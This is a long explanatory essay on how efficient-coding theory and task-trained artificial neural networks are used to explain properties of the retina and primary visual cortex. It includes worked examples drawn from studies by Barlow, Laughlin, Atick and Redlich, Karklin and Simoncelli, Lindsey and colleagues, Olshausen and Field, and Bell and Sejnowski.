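# Explaining the Senses by Training Artificial Networks: From Barlow's Efficient Coding to Modern Vision Models

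## Why a sense works as it does, and how a trained network can test the answer

A functional explanation of a sense explains why eyes, ears or the brain areas behind them have some property by describing what that property is good for. Such explanations are easy to propose but hard to check, because nobody can rerun evolution or raise a child in a world with different light. Artificial neural networks, which are computer programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples, offer a partial substitute for these experiments. A researcher can train a network on natural images or sounds, or on a task that an animal has to perform, and then check whether the property appears without anyone having deliberately built it in.

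People are much worse at recognising faces when they are upside down, and the loss is larger than for most other objects. A neuroscientist can study how this happens by finding out which brain areas respond to faces, what their neurons respond to, and where the processing of an inverted face goes wrong. A complete answer would still leave open why the visual system works this way. Humans may be born with machinery for upright faces. Or any system that spends years telling hundreds of upright faces apart might develop this difficulty, and would have the same difficulty with upside-down cars if it had spent those years on upright cars.

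In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information: what it computes and why (the computational level), which representations and procedures it uses, and which physical parts carry them out. Functional explanations belong to the computational level, so the same explanation can hold for both a brain and a computer program.

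### Redundant signals and limited neurons

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, compared the sensory physiology of the time to the study of a bird's wing by someone who did not know that birds fly. That person could correctly describe the feathers, the strong muscles and the light build and still not understand the wing. A sensory relay is any point where neurons pass a message on to other neurons. Barlow wanted a summary of what these relays do, comparable to saying of a wing that "it pushes air downwards".

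The answer Barlow spent most time on came from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. The information in a message depends only on how improbable the message was. A message of probability *P* carries −log₂ *P* bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a certain message carries none. The average information *H* of a source is the sum of −*P* log₂ *P* over all its possible messages. A channel, such as a bundle of nerve fibres, has a capacity *C*, the most information it can carry per second. If messages last *T* seconds on average, their redundancy is 1 − *H*/(*CT*), the fraction of the capacity they leave unused.

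Natural signals are highly redundant because their parts predict one another. Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, showed this with a guessing game. The picture was a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk against a white wall, divided into 4,000 cells. Players went through the cells in order, guessing the colour of each until they were right. Blind guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but the six players made between 13 and 26. Attneave estimated from this that the picture held between 34 and 156 bits out of a possible 6,340, which makes it 97.5 to 99.5 per cent redundant. The errors fell where colours changed, especially where an edge changed direction, because everywhere else the next cell continued the pattern of its neighbours.

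The picture was contrived, as Attneave admitted, and a player would have far more to guess in a photograph of a forest. But neighbouring points in a forest also tend to be alike, and the brain has to make use of that. Attneave cited Polyak's estimate that the retina contains at least four million cones. If each either fires or does not, together they have 2 to the power of 4,000,000 possible states, and no brain could keep a separate neuron for each. Attneave concluded that a major function of perception is probably to strip away some of the redundancy and describe the scene more compactly.

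Barlow turned this into a hypothesis about neurons: sensory relays recode their messages so that redundancy falls while little information disappears. This is the root of what researchers now call efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory neurons represent natural signals with as little waste of their limited capacity as possible. Barlow's smallest example has two fibres, A and B, entering a relay and two fibres, X and Y, leaving it. In any short interval each fibre either carries an impulse or does not, so there are four possible inputs and four possible outputs. One can pair them in 24 ways without losing anything. Barlow's rule is to give the commonest input the output with no impulses, and the rarest input the output with two. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that B rarely fires without A:

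| Input | Times in 100 intervals | Output | Impulses in | Impulses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 80 | neither | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 12 | X | 24 | 12 |
| A alone | 7 | Y | 7 | 7 |
| B alone | 1 | X and Y | 1 | 2 |

The number of impulses falls from 32 to 21, and anyone who knows the code can still work out exactly what A and B did. Under Barlow's definition of capacity, which takes the average impulse rate into account, the redundancy in this example drops from 24 per cent to 1 per cent. The code can leave expected events unreported because the receiver assumes they happened, just as newspaper readers assume the sun set last night without being told.

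Fibre Y now fires exactly when A and B differ. A physiologist who compared Y's firing with A alone, or with B alone, would be baffled. The response makes sense only as part of an efficient code for inputs with these frequencies. Barlow predicted more generally that a relay's outputs may correspond to rather complex features of the input, and that the recoding should change when the stimuli's probabilities change.

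Barlow's argument left two gaps. First, he treated the nerve pathway as noiseless for simplicity, but noise matters a good deal in the retina, where the simplest form of redundancy reduction is whitening, the removal of correlations between neighbouring points. Second, *n* fibres with *m* levels of activity each allow (*m*ⁿ)! possible codes, so except in toy cases nobody could work out the best code by hand, and certainly not for real images.

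### Representing a signal or serving a task

Barlow also discussed a different hypothesis, that relays detect "passwords", stimuli with a key significance for the animal. For example, a small moving object makes a frog turn, hop closer and snap, while a large one overhead may make it dive for cover. Certain cells in the frog's retina respond vigorously to the kind of stimulus that triggers the hunt, and Barlow suggested that they detect "snapworthy" objects. Such a relay can discard most of what reaches the eye, whereas a redundancy-reducing relay keeps nearly all of it.

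A sense can be adapted to natural statistics, the regularities in the images or sounds it encounters, or to a task, in which case it extracts what behaviour needs. Barlow did not regard the two as exclusive, and a real eye is probably adapted to both. But they can conflict. For example, the brain needs the average amount of light entering the eye to set the width of the pupil, and Barlow noted that a redundancy-reducing code tends to subtract such averages.

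Efficient coding alone does not determine which information an animal needs for its tasks. A perfectly efficient code could use its capacity to represent leaf texture and omit a snake. Geisler, Najemnik and Ing (2009), in *Optimal stimulus encoders for natural tasks*, objected that statistical analysis of natural signals gives little insight into which statistics matter for which task, and that some may not matter for any task the animal performs. Burge and Jaini (2017), in *Accuracy Maximization Analysis for Sensory-Perceptual Tasks*, made the same objection, quoting Eero Simoncelli and Bruno Olshausen's remark that the hypothesis "does not say anything about what information should be represented".

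Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, looked for cases in which the two kinds of adaptation predict different responses. One was a cell type in the blowfly's eye that signals contrast, an old success of efficient coding. If the fly's eye serves to minimise mistakes about which of two contrasts is greater, the cell's response curve should match the cumulative distribution of contrasts in the fly's surroundings, but it does so only roughly. If instead food value varies with contrast, so that confusing two very different contrasts harms the fly more than confusing two similar ones, the best curve is slightly different, and it passes almost exactly through the measurements without any fitted parameter. This result is suggestive at most, because nobody knows how contrast relates to food for a blowfly, and Schaffner and colleagues themselves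 call it anecdotal.

Their experiments with people are better evidence because the researchers controlled the rewards. Participants chose which of two striped patches was closer to diagonal. In one condition, every correct choice earned the same amount. In the other, the payment grew with how diagonal the chosen patch was. Both conditions used the same mix of orientations, in which near-diagonal patches were rare. Under graded payment, practice improved accuracy more for the rare, valuable diagonals, whereas a code adapted only to how often each orientation appeared should have been the same in both conditions. Networks with limited capacity, trained on the same task, confirmed the result.

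### Ideal observers, and where they run out

For some tasks, one can calculate what perfect adaptation would look like. *Image-Computable Ideal Observers for Tasks with Natural Stimuli* (Burge, 2020) defines an ideal observer as a theoretical observer that performs a specific perceptual task optimally, given the available information and the physical and biological constraints. If the goal is to be right as often as possible, the ideal observer chooses the category *i* with the highest probability *p*(*i* | *R*) given the neural response *R*.

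Suppose the task is to say whether a known faint pattern is present on a screen of random noise that is independent at each pixel. The ideal observer multiplies each pixel's brightness by the pattern's value at that place, adds up the products and answers "present" if the sum exceeds a threshold. A researcher can then compare people's performance with the ideal observer's. If the two rise and fall together as the pattern changes, the task and the available information explain the changes in people's performance. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* describes another use of this analysis, which is to separate limits imposed by the eye's early encoding from inefficiencies in the later decision.

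The calculation needs the probability of every possible response given every possible answer. When the pattern is known and the noise is simple, a formula gives these probabilities. For recognizing a friend's face, the formula would have to cover each person at each angle, in each light, and with each expression and haircut, and nobody can write it down. As a result, according to Burge's 2020 review, most of what researchers have learned about vision from ideal observers comes from relatively simple tasks and stimuli.

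Geisler and colleagues tried to extend the method to natural images. They looked for the receptive fields (the patterns of input to which a neuron responds) that would best support an ideal decision from a handful of noisy model neurons. Simulating the ideal observer for every candidate set of receptive fields was impractical, so they used an approximation and added neurons one at a time. In one demonstration the task was to identify individual patches, 12 pixels on a side, from a set of 200, which is much simpler than recognising a friend. Burge and Jaini say scaling up is difficult because every training image needs a correct label, such as the true depth of the surface it shows, and because computing time grows with the square of the number of images. Their remedy was to repeatedly calculate which small changes to the receptive fields would reduce the error and make those changes, which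 is also how artificial networks are trained.

### A network from the unit up

Unlike an ideal observer, an artificial network is not guaranteed to be optimal, but it can take on tasks for which no formula exists. It is built from units, each a crude version of a neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. Iyer and Burge (2019), in *The statistics of how natural images drive the responses of neurons*, name three components that even a basic model of an early visual neuron requires: a receptive field, a normalisation that adjusts the response to the surrounding signal, and noise. A plain unit has only the receptive field.

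The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the pixels of an image or the samples of a sound, each later layer receives the outputs of the one before, and the last layer gives the answer. A network with many layers between the first and the last is called "deep". Without the simple function inside each unit, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

Networks for images usually rely on convolution, which applies the same small pattern of weights at every position. For example, a pattern might multiply three neighbouring pixels by −1, 0 and +1 and add the results. The sum is zero on a uniform surface and large where dark changes to light, so applying the pattern across the picture produces a map of its dark-to-light edges. A layer contains many such patterns, each with its own map. Training sets the weights, but the builder decides to use the same ones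 everywhere. So when researchers report that a property emerged without being built in, their claim is worth checking against what the architecture already contained.

The training task is what the network has to do, such as removing noise, naming objects or predicting the next video frame. The objective defines that task precisely, as a quantity to minimise or maximise. For naming objects, the last layer gives a probability to each name, and the usual objective is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct name. Barlow's measure of information uses the same formula, which here measures how unexpected the correct name was under the network's probabilities. Geisler and colleagues minimised the same kind of average to find their receptive fields.

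Training starts from random weights. For each weight *w* the computer calculates the slope of the objective *L*, that is, how much *L* would change if *w* changed slightly, and then moves the weight a little way downhill:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* sets the size of the step. Take a single unit with weight 0.5 and input 2, whose output should be 3. It gives 1, so the squared error is 4. The slope is −8, and with *η* = 0.05 the weight moves to 0.9. The output is now 1.8 and the squared error 1.44. Gradient descent, as this procedure is called, repeats the step over many examples for all the weights at once, which in a large network can be more than a hundred million. The correct answers may come from people, who label each photograph (supervised training), or from the data themselves, as when the target is the next frame of a video (self-supervised training).

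### From a trained network to a "why"

A test of a functional explanation then goes as follows.

1. The researcher chooses a training task, the signals to train on, and any biological constraints that might matter, such as the blur of the eye's lens, the noise of neurons or a small number of fibres.
2. The researcher trains the network on that task alone. No recordings from brains and no human judgements about the property in question enter the training. The result is a task-optimised network.
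3. The researcher runs on the network the experiments that others have run on people or animals. This takes a read-out, a rule that turns the network's internal activity into a response comparable with a person's. For a comparison with neurons, the researcher usually fits a mapping from network activity to recorded activity on some stimuli and tests it on others.
4. The researcher changes one ingredient, such as the task, the signals or a constraint, trains a new network and checks whether the match disappears.

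The fourth step matters most. If a network trained to recognise faces does worse on inverted ones, the cause could be convolution or training on photographs in general. But if a network with the same architecture, trained to name objects, does no worse on inverted faces, the likely cause is the training on faces. Researchers can also test whether the same effect appears in other cases where the explanation predicts it. Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained networks to identify makes and models of car, and The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* reports that these networks had trouble with upside-down cars.

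Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, argue that this method gives researchers a way to address "why" questions, which neuroscience has asked less often than "how" questions. They propose asking when the properties of networks optimised for a task mirror the behaviour and neural responses of humans performing the same task. They see recent successes in both vision and hearing.

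The reasoning is roughly that training, like evolution and individual learning, is a search for a good solution to a task. The network has no access to the brain's solution. Kanwisher told The Transmitter that the similarity between the network and the brain "did not have to be", given that one is a computer program and the other biological tissue. If networks optimised for one task develop a human peculiarity and networks optimised for other tasks do not, the peculiarity looks like a consequence of solving that task well, and people plausibly have it for the same reason. Evolution need not have worked by gradient descent, but the argument does assume that both searches reach similar solutions because the task requires them, and critics dispute that assumption.

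## The retina: removing redundancy under noise and limited capacity

Photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals, which pass through other neurons to the ganglion cells. About a million ganglion cell fibres form the human optic nerve, which carries everything the brain learns from an image. Because of this limit, efficient coding should apply to ganglion cells if it applies anywhere. An early and much simpler example came from a fly.

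### One cell with a limited range

A class of neurons in the fly's compound eye receives signals directly from the photoreceptors and responds to contrast, the amount by which a point is brighter or darker than the average. Each cell responds with a graded change in voltage and has to fit every contrast into a fixed voltage range. Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, compared the cells' response curve with the contrasts that occur in natural scenes. The curve roughly followed the cumulative distribution of those contrasts, so a contrast greater than 70 per cent of those in the fly's surroundings produced a response about 70 per cent of the way up the range.

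To see why this is efficient, suppose the cell has only four distinguishable response levels. If natural scenes produce them with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, each response carries on average

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

If all four levels are equally common, each response carries 2 bits, the most that four levels allow. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, uses the same arithmetic for storing an imaginary creature's DNA on a disk. There the remedy is to give common bases shorter codewords. A cell with a fixed set of levels cannot do that, but it can change which contrasts lead to which level, so that a quarter of natural contrasts fall into each. With many fine levels, this rule becomes

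*r*(*c*) = *r*ₘₐₓ · *P*(contrast ≤ *c*),

which is the cumulative distribution. The curve is steep where contrasts are common and flat where they are rare.

The rule assumes that noise is equally strong at every response level and that all confusions harm the fly equally. Schaffner and colleagues dropped the second assumption.

### Whitening, and where it has to stop

Neighbouring cells can waste capacity even if each uses its range perfectly. Neighbouring points in an image tend to have similar brightness, so adjacent fibres would mostly carry the same signal. Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich worked out a solution in papers of 1990 and 1992. They treated an image as a sum of striped patterns, from very broad to very fine. The fineness of the stripes is their spatial frequency *f*, and the power *S*(*f*) measures how much contrast the image has at that frequency. In natural images, power falls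 roughly as 1/*f*², so stripes twice as fine have a quarter of the power. This dominance of broad stripes is another way of describing the similarity of neighbouring points.

Without noise, an efficient retina would amplify each frequency by 1/√*S*(*f*), which is proportional to *f*. All frequencies would then have equal power, and the outputs would no longer be correlated. This is called whitening, by analogy with white light, which mixes all the colours.

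But photoreceptors are noisy, and their noise has about the same power *N* at every frequency. For very fine stripes the image is weaker than the noise, so whitening would mostly amplify noise. Atick notes that redundancy is what allows a receiver to tell signal from noise, so a noisy system should keep some of it. If nine neighbouring receptors report the same brightness and a tenth disagrees, the tenth is probably wrong. Atick and Redlich therefore combined whitening with a filter that suppresses noise. In simplified form, the combined gain is

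*K*(*f*) = 1/√*S*(*f*) × *S*(*f*)/(*S*(*f*) + *N*).

The first factor whitens, and the second is the share of the power at that frequency that comes from the image. The table sets *S*(*f*) = 1/*f*², with *N* = 1/16 for bright light and *N* = 1 for dim light, where the noise is stronger relative to the image:

| Frequency | Power of the image | Whitening alone | Combined gain, bright light | Combined gain, dim light |
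|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 1/64 | 8 | 1.60 | 0.12 |

In bright light, the filter responds most strongly to middle spatial frequencies. It must respond little to uniform light, so the positive and negative weights in its receptive field have to nearly cancel. It must also respond little to the finest stripes, so the centre of the field has to be wide enough to average over several receptors. If the field is compact and has no preferred direction, the result is a small disc of positive weights inside a ring of negative ones, or the reverse, which is the centre-surround receptive field typical of ganglion cells. ON cells fire when the centre is brighter than the surround, and OFF cells fire when it is darker. In dim light, the filter responds most strongly to lower frequencies, so the centre should widen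 and the surround should have less effect.

The theory predicts round fields because it assumes that a field has no preferred direction. It only determines how strongly the retina should pass each frequency, and a set of oriented fields, each preferring edges at one angle, could together pass the same frequencies. Karklin and Simoncelli (2011) therefore say in *Efficient coding of natural images with a population of noisy Linear-Nonlinear neurons* that the theory does not explain why the fields are round. Atick and Redlich also tested their filter against human sensitivity to faint stripes (the contrast sensitivity function), which depends on the brain as well as the retina.

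Recordings from salamander retinas test the theory more directly, with mixed results. When the retinas received flickering patterns with the correlations of natural scenes, the ganglion cells' firing was much less correlated than the patterns were. For cells 0.3 millimetres apart, the reduction was 92 per cent. The surrounds accounted for only about a quarter of this reduction. About 60 per cent came from nonlinear processing, mainly high firing thresholds, which keep cells silent most of the time so that two cells seldom fire together. The rest came from noise, which makes responses less alike without improving the code. The theory also requires the surround to cancel the centre exactly in bright light, but in macaque monkeys the surround is only about half as strong as the centre.

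High thresholds are also efficient, for a reason the linear theory leaves out. Ganglion cells send spikes, and a low spike count is an unreliable signal because its random variation is large relative to its size. A typical salamander cell fires about once a second on average. Calculations show that it would transmit the most information by staying silent 94.5 per cent of the time and firing at 20 spikes a second for the rest. The fly's cell, whose output is a voltage, has a smooth response curve instead.

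### Training noisy neurons

Karklin and Simoncelli trained a model in which both the receptive fields and the response curves could change. Each of its 100 neurons looks at a patch of a photograph, 16 pixels on a side, and responds with

*r*ⱼ = *f*ⱼ(*w*ⱼ · (*x* + *n*ₓ)) + *n*ᵣ.

Here *x* is the patch, *w*ⱼ is the neuron's receptive field and *f*ⱼ is its response curve, which can take any rising shape. The terms *n*ₓ and *n*ᵣ are noise at the input and the output. Training maximises

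*I*(*X*; *R*) − Σ λⱼ⟨*r*ⱼ⟩,

where *I*(*X*; *R*) is the information that the responses carry about the images, ⟨*r*ⱼ⟩ is a neuron's average firing and λⱼ is the price of a spike. Karklin and Simoncelli set the prices so that each neuron fired about one spike per image, and they chose the output noise to match the high variability of real ganglion cells. They did not whiten the photographs beforehand, so any whitening had to come from training.

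The trained neurons had centre-surround fields, and their response curves stayed at zero up to a threshold and then rose. They formed separate populations of 41 ON and 59 OFF neurons, each covering the whole patch. The ON fields were larger. Primate retinas have the same asymmetry. All these features emerged from an objective that refers only to information and spikes.

Noise was essential, because with little of it in the input or output, the same training produced fields tuned to edges at particular angles, like those of neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Efficient-coding models had tended to give this result. Doi and Lewicki, in *A Theory of Retinal Population Coding*, had pointed out that it matches V1 but not the retina, which was a problem for a theory that should apply to the eye first. Karklin and Simoncelli also found that, under strong noise, the fields from the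 low-noise model transmitted about 10 bits fewer per patch at the same firing rate, or needed about 50 per cent more spikes to transmit the same amount.

This leaves the edge detectors of V1 unexplained. V1 receives whatever noise the retina adds, so a model without noise describes it poorly. Karklin and Simoncelli say they do not treat their low-noise result as a prediction about the cortex.

### Why there are several types of ganglion cell

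Primate retinas have about 20 types of ganglion cell, and each type covers the whole visual field. Midget and parasol cells, counting the ON and OFF versions of each, make up 68 per cent of the total. Parasol cells are about a third as common as midget cells, but have larger receptive fields and respond faster and more strongly. In *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding* (2018), Ocko, Lindsey and colleagues asked why the retina has both rather than a single intermediate type.

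Ocko and colleagues' proof starts with two photoreceptors. Suppose each receptor's signal has a typical size of 1 and the two signals have a correlation of 0.8. With one type of cell, each of two cells could copy one receptor, for a total firing of 1 + 1 = 2. With two types, one cell could encode the sum of the signals divided by √2, and the other the difference divided by √2. The sum cell's signal has a typical size of √1.8, or 1.34, and the difference cell's √0.2, or 0.45. Total firing falls to 1.79, a saving of about 11 per cent, because the receptors usually agree and the difference cell fires little. A decoder can still recover the receptors' signals just as accurately. The energy saved depends on how energy use grows with firing. If it grew with the square of the rate, both arrangements would use 2 units and there would be no reason to have two types. They argue that energy use is roughly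 proportional to the firing rate.

In natural movies, power falls as spatial frequency *k* and temporal frequency ω rise, approximately as 1/(*k*²ω²). Away from zero frequency, most of the power is therefore in broad patterns that change quickly and fine patterns that change slowly. When Ocko and colleagues searched for the best pair of cell types, each type specialised in one of these. The cells for fine, slow patterns had small fields and had to be numerous to cover the image, like midget cells, while those for broad, fast patterns were few, large and sensitive, like parasol cells. With the same limit on total firing, two types reconstructed the movie with 34 per cent less error than one.

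They chose the firing budget to make midget cells 93 per cent of the total, as in parts of the primate retina, so that figure is not evidence for the theory. The evidence comes from how the share of midget cells changes with the density of ganglion cells, which falls about a thousandfold from the centre of the retina to its edge. The share of midget cells falls with it, and the model closely follows the measured decline with one adjustable parameter, which sets the units of density.

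This calculation treats the cells as linear, so it cannot distinguish ON from OFF. To separate them, Ocko and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. It had to reconstruct a movie from the activity of model cells whose firing rates could not be negative, with penalties on firing and connection strength. The cells developed into ON and OFF versions of both types, with centre-surround fields. However, the researchers had fixed the number of types at four and paired them in equal sizes, and the movies were artificial noise with 1/(*k*²ω²) statistics instead of real footage. The later *Efficient coding, channel capacity, and the emergence of retinal mosaics* uses efficient coding to predict the formation of the types themselves, including which types are most informative when capacity is limited.

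Ocko and colleagues could not find a good match for the mouse. Its most numerous ganglion cell, W3, seems to serve as an alarm for predators overhead and ignores most other things. This cell is closer to Barlow's "passwords" than to an efficient summary of the scene.

### A bottleneck in a network that names objects

Largely the same group then trained networks to classify objects. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, used greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. Two convolutional layers represented the retina. Up to four more convolutional layers and a final classification stage represented the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition. The researchers trained the whole network on the task and varied the number of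 maps in the second retinal layer, which represented the optic nerve. They trained ten networks of each design from different random weights.

When the retina's output layer had 32 maps, as many as the layers around it, most of its receptive fields were oriented. Reducing it to four maps, two or one made them centre-surround, and oriented fields appeared one layer later, where the network widened again. Centre-surround fields also come before oriented ones in the mammalian visual system. The oriented units mostly combined centre-surround units lying along the direction of their edge, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had proposed for V1. In mammals, the lateral geniculate nucleus relays signals from the retina to V1. It has centre-surround fields and about as many neurons as the optic nerve has fibres. When Lindsey and colleagues added a second narrow layer to represent it, that layer developed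 centre-surround fields too.

Reducing the number of maps reduces the number of both neurons and cell types, because all the units in a map share their weights. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave every retinal unit its own weights while keeping the number of units small. Centre-surround fields still emerged, and the units fell into two clusters, ON and OFF. So the shortage of neurons seems to matter, rather than the shortage of cell types. The retina's output was a bottleneck only relative to the layers on either side of it. It was never narrower than the image, because even a single map had as many units as the image had pixels.

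Lindsey and colleagues also tried to produce centre-surround fields as Karklin and Simoncelli had, by adding noise to the images and penalising retinal activity, without a bottleneck. The fields stayed oriented at every setting where the network could still do its task. The two models differ in many ways, so this does not refute the earlier result. At least two different sets of constraints can therefore produce a centre-surround field, and we cannot tell from the shape of the field alone which set shaped the eye.

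The more distinctive prediction is that retinas should differ between species according to how much visual processing follows them. As the researchers added layers after the retina, its responses became more linear, or closer to a weighted sum of pixels. With four layers and the narrowest bottleneck, a linear model explained 90 per cent of the variance in the responses. A simple decoder could reconstruct the image better from the retina of a deep network, but could classify the objects better from the retina of a shallow one. With few layers after it, the retina has to start recognising objects itself, whereas in a deeper network it can pass the image on for later layers to do so.

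If animals follow the same pattern, those with small visual brains should have retinas full of feature detectors, and those with large ones should have retinas that mostly transmit. The most common ganglion cells in mice and primates fit this prediction. In the mouse they are W3 cells, which are feature detectors and make up 13 per cent of the total. In primates they are the nearly linear midget cells, which make up about half of all ganglion cells and over 95 per cent of those in the central retina. On this view, efficient coding and feature detection are two ends of a range, and a species' place on it depends on the size of its visual brain.

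I would put less weight on the species comparison than on the bottleneck experiments.

The facts about mice and primates were already known, and primate parasol cells and some cat ganglion cells are nonlinear too. Nobody had recorded complete populations of ganglion cells from different species under the same natural scenes. The networks also received only still pictures, while most known feature detectors in the retina respond to motion.

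Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, repeated the comparison of depths with a different small network and the colour version of the same photographs. The networks had two to five layers, the first of which stood for the retina. First-layer units were more selective in two-layer networks than in deeper ones, responding strongly to a few images and little to the others, and a linear decoder could name the object from them more accurately. Units were also more selective when the first layer had more units of different kinds, and less selective when the network had more categories to name, so an animal's range of tasks could matter as well as the size of its brain. Slapik suggests that primates combine both arrangements, with midget cells in the central retina supplying the long ventral stream and more specialised cells further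 out supplying the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that reacts quickly to looming objects. The study strengthens the claim about networks but adds no new measurements from animals.

### Barlow's second thoughts

In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow argued that his original hypothesis was right to draw attention to redundancy but had overemphasised compression and saving neurons. The regularities in sensory signals are also what an animal knows about its surroundings, and it needs them to recognise things and predict what comes next. The anatomy beyond the optic nerve supports him, because V1 has far more neurons than the nerve has fibres. Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision*, cite Barlow's change of mind as an example of the scepticism that models of the visual brain deserve.

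One reply is that noise makes the extra neurons useful. If each neuron is noisy and has limited capacity, the best code spreads the image over more neurons than it would otherwise need and keeps some redundancy to protect against errors. Another is that the brain may reduce statistical dependence gradually, over several stages, even while the number of neurons grows. If either reply is right, not every relay should pass on as compact a message as possible. That goal is still reasonable for the retina, because the optic nerve is narrow. Lindsey and colleagues' networks are consistent with this difference between the retina and later stages, since their centre-surround fields persisted while the layers stayed narrow and gave way to oriented ones once the number of units grew.

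## Primary visual cortex and the auditory nerve: one result from several objectives

V1 neurons and retinal ganglion cells respond to different patterns. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, recorded from single V1 cells in 24 anaesthetised cats while shining spots and slits of light into the animals' eyes. They studied 45 cells closely. One cell responded weakly to a small spot in the centre of its receptive field and not at all to a large spot covering the whole field. A narrow vertical slit made it fire strongly, and a horizontal slit had no effect.

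The layout of the field explains these responses. Light in a narrow upright strip excited the cell, and light on either side inhibited it. A vertical slit filled the strip and missed the sides, while a horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and more of the sides, so the effects cancelled. Other cells had horizontal or slanted strips. Some had one excitatory and one inhibitory region side by side, and responded best when a border between light and dark lined up with the boundary between the regions. Hubel and Wiesel later named these cells simple cells. Their fields are localised (each covers a small part of the image), oriented, and bandpass (they respond to stripes within a limited range of widths).

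### Rebuilding an image from a few features

Whitening, the form of efficient coding that suits the retina, does not lead to such fields, because it removes correlations between pairs of points, and describing a line or an edge takes at least three. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, demonstrated this with a picture of squiggly lines. They measured how pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart varied together, and a new image that a computer built to match those statistics had no lines. The lines reappeared when they matched the statistics of three-by-three blocks of pixels instead.

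Earlier attempts to learn V1-like features had often used principal component analysis, which finds patterns whose strengths are uncorrelated and that account for as much of the variation between images as possible. On patches of natural scenes, it finds wavy patterns that extend across the whole patch. The patterns look the same when the analysis is run on artificial noise that has the power spectrum of natural images but no edges.

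In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, proposed a different objective. They described each image patch *I* as a weighted sum of features φᵢ:

*I*(*x*, *y*) ≈ Σ *a*ᵢ φᵢ(*x*, *y*).

The features are the same for every patch. The weights *a*ᵢ, which represent the activity of the model's units, change from patch to patch. Training minimises

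*E* = Σ [*I* − Σ *a*ᵢφᵢ]² + λ Σ *S*(*a*ᵢ/σ).

The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, summed over all pixels. The second is a penalty on activity, where λ sets its importance and σ is a scaling constant. One choice of penalty was *S*(*a*) = log(1 + *a*²). With σ = 1, two patterns of activity with the same sum of squares can have different penalties. If one unit has an activity of 2 and another is silent, the penalty is log 5, or 1.61. If both have an activity of 1.41, the penalty is 2 log 3, or 2.20. The penalty therefore favours sparse codes, in which a few units are strongly active and the rest are close to zero.

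Sparseness is a way to pursue Barlow's goal. A unit that is nearly always silent has low entropy, so making a code sparse lowers the entropies of its individual units. The joint entropy of several units is at most the sum of their individual entropies, and equals that sum only when the units are independent. If the code keeps the information about the image, lowering the individual entropies therefore has to reduce the overlap between units.

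The algorithm alternates between two steps.

1. It holds the features fixed and finds the activities that minimise *E* for each patch. A unit becomes more active the better its feature matches the patch, and less active the more its feature overlaps with those of other active units. The penalty pulls every activity towards zero.
2. It holds the activities fixed and changes each feature slightly:

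Δφᵢ = *η*⟨*a*ᵢ(*I* − *Î*)⟩

where *Î* is the reconstruction and the angle brackets denote an average over many patches. Each feature moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed while its unit was active.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 features, starting from random patterns, on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The features stopped changing after about 400,000 patches. Nearly all were localised, oriented and bandpass, and together they covered all positions, orientations and scales. On average they responded to a range of spatial frequencies 1.1 octaves wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 octaves for simple cells. They were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells. The reconstruction error was 10 per cent of the images' variance.

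Olshausen and Field did not build edges into their model, but they did give it some help. They whitened the photographs and filtered out the finest detail beforehand. They also chose sparseness because they suspected that a few features out of a large set could describe any given natural image. When they ran the algorithm on artificial images assembled from a few known components, it recovered those components. The algorithm finds sparse structure when images contain it, and in natural scenes that structure is localised and oriented.

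### Independent components

In 1992, Barlow and David Tolhurst asked, "Why do we have edge detectors?" Bell and Sejnowski (1997) took up the question in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*. They looked for filters whose outputs are statistically independent, without explicitly requiring sparseness. Independence is a stronger requirement than zero correlation. Suppose one output always has the same size as another but a random sign. Their correlation is zero, but knowing one output still tells you the size of the other.

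Their network passes each filter's output through an S-shaped function that keeps it between 0 and 1, and training maximises the joint entropy of the results. For two outputs this is

*H*(*y*₁, *y*₂) = *H*(*y*₁) + *H*(*y*₂) − *I*(*y*₁, *y*₂),

where *I* is the information that the outputs share. Increasing the joint entropy tends to reduce *I*, which is zero for independent outputs. This method is a form of independent component analysis, and researchers had already used it to separate voices in mixed recordings.

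Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches from four natural scenes, and most became localised and oriented. They also showed that many different sets of filters make the outputs uncorrelated, including the wavy patterns of principal component analysis and a set of tiny centre-surround filters like those of the retina. Requiring the outputs to be independent selects a set between these two extremes. Its outputs were also the sparsest. Kurtosis measures how often values are either near zero or extreme, and is zero for a bell curve. It averaged 10.0 for the independent filters, compared with 3.7 for the principal components and 4.5 for the centre-surround filters.

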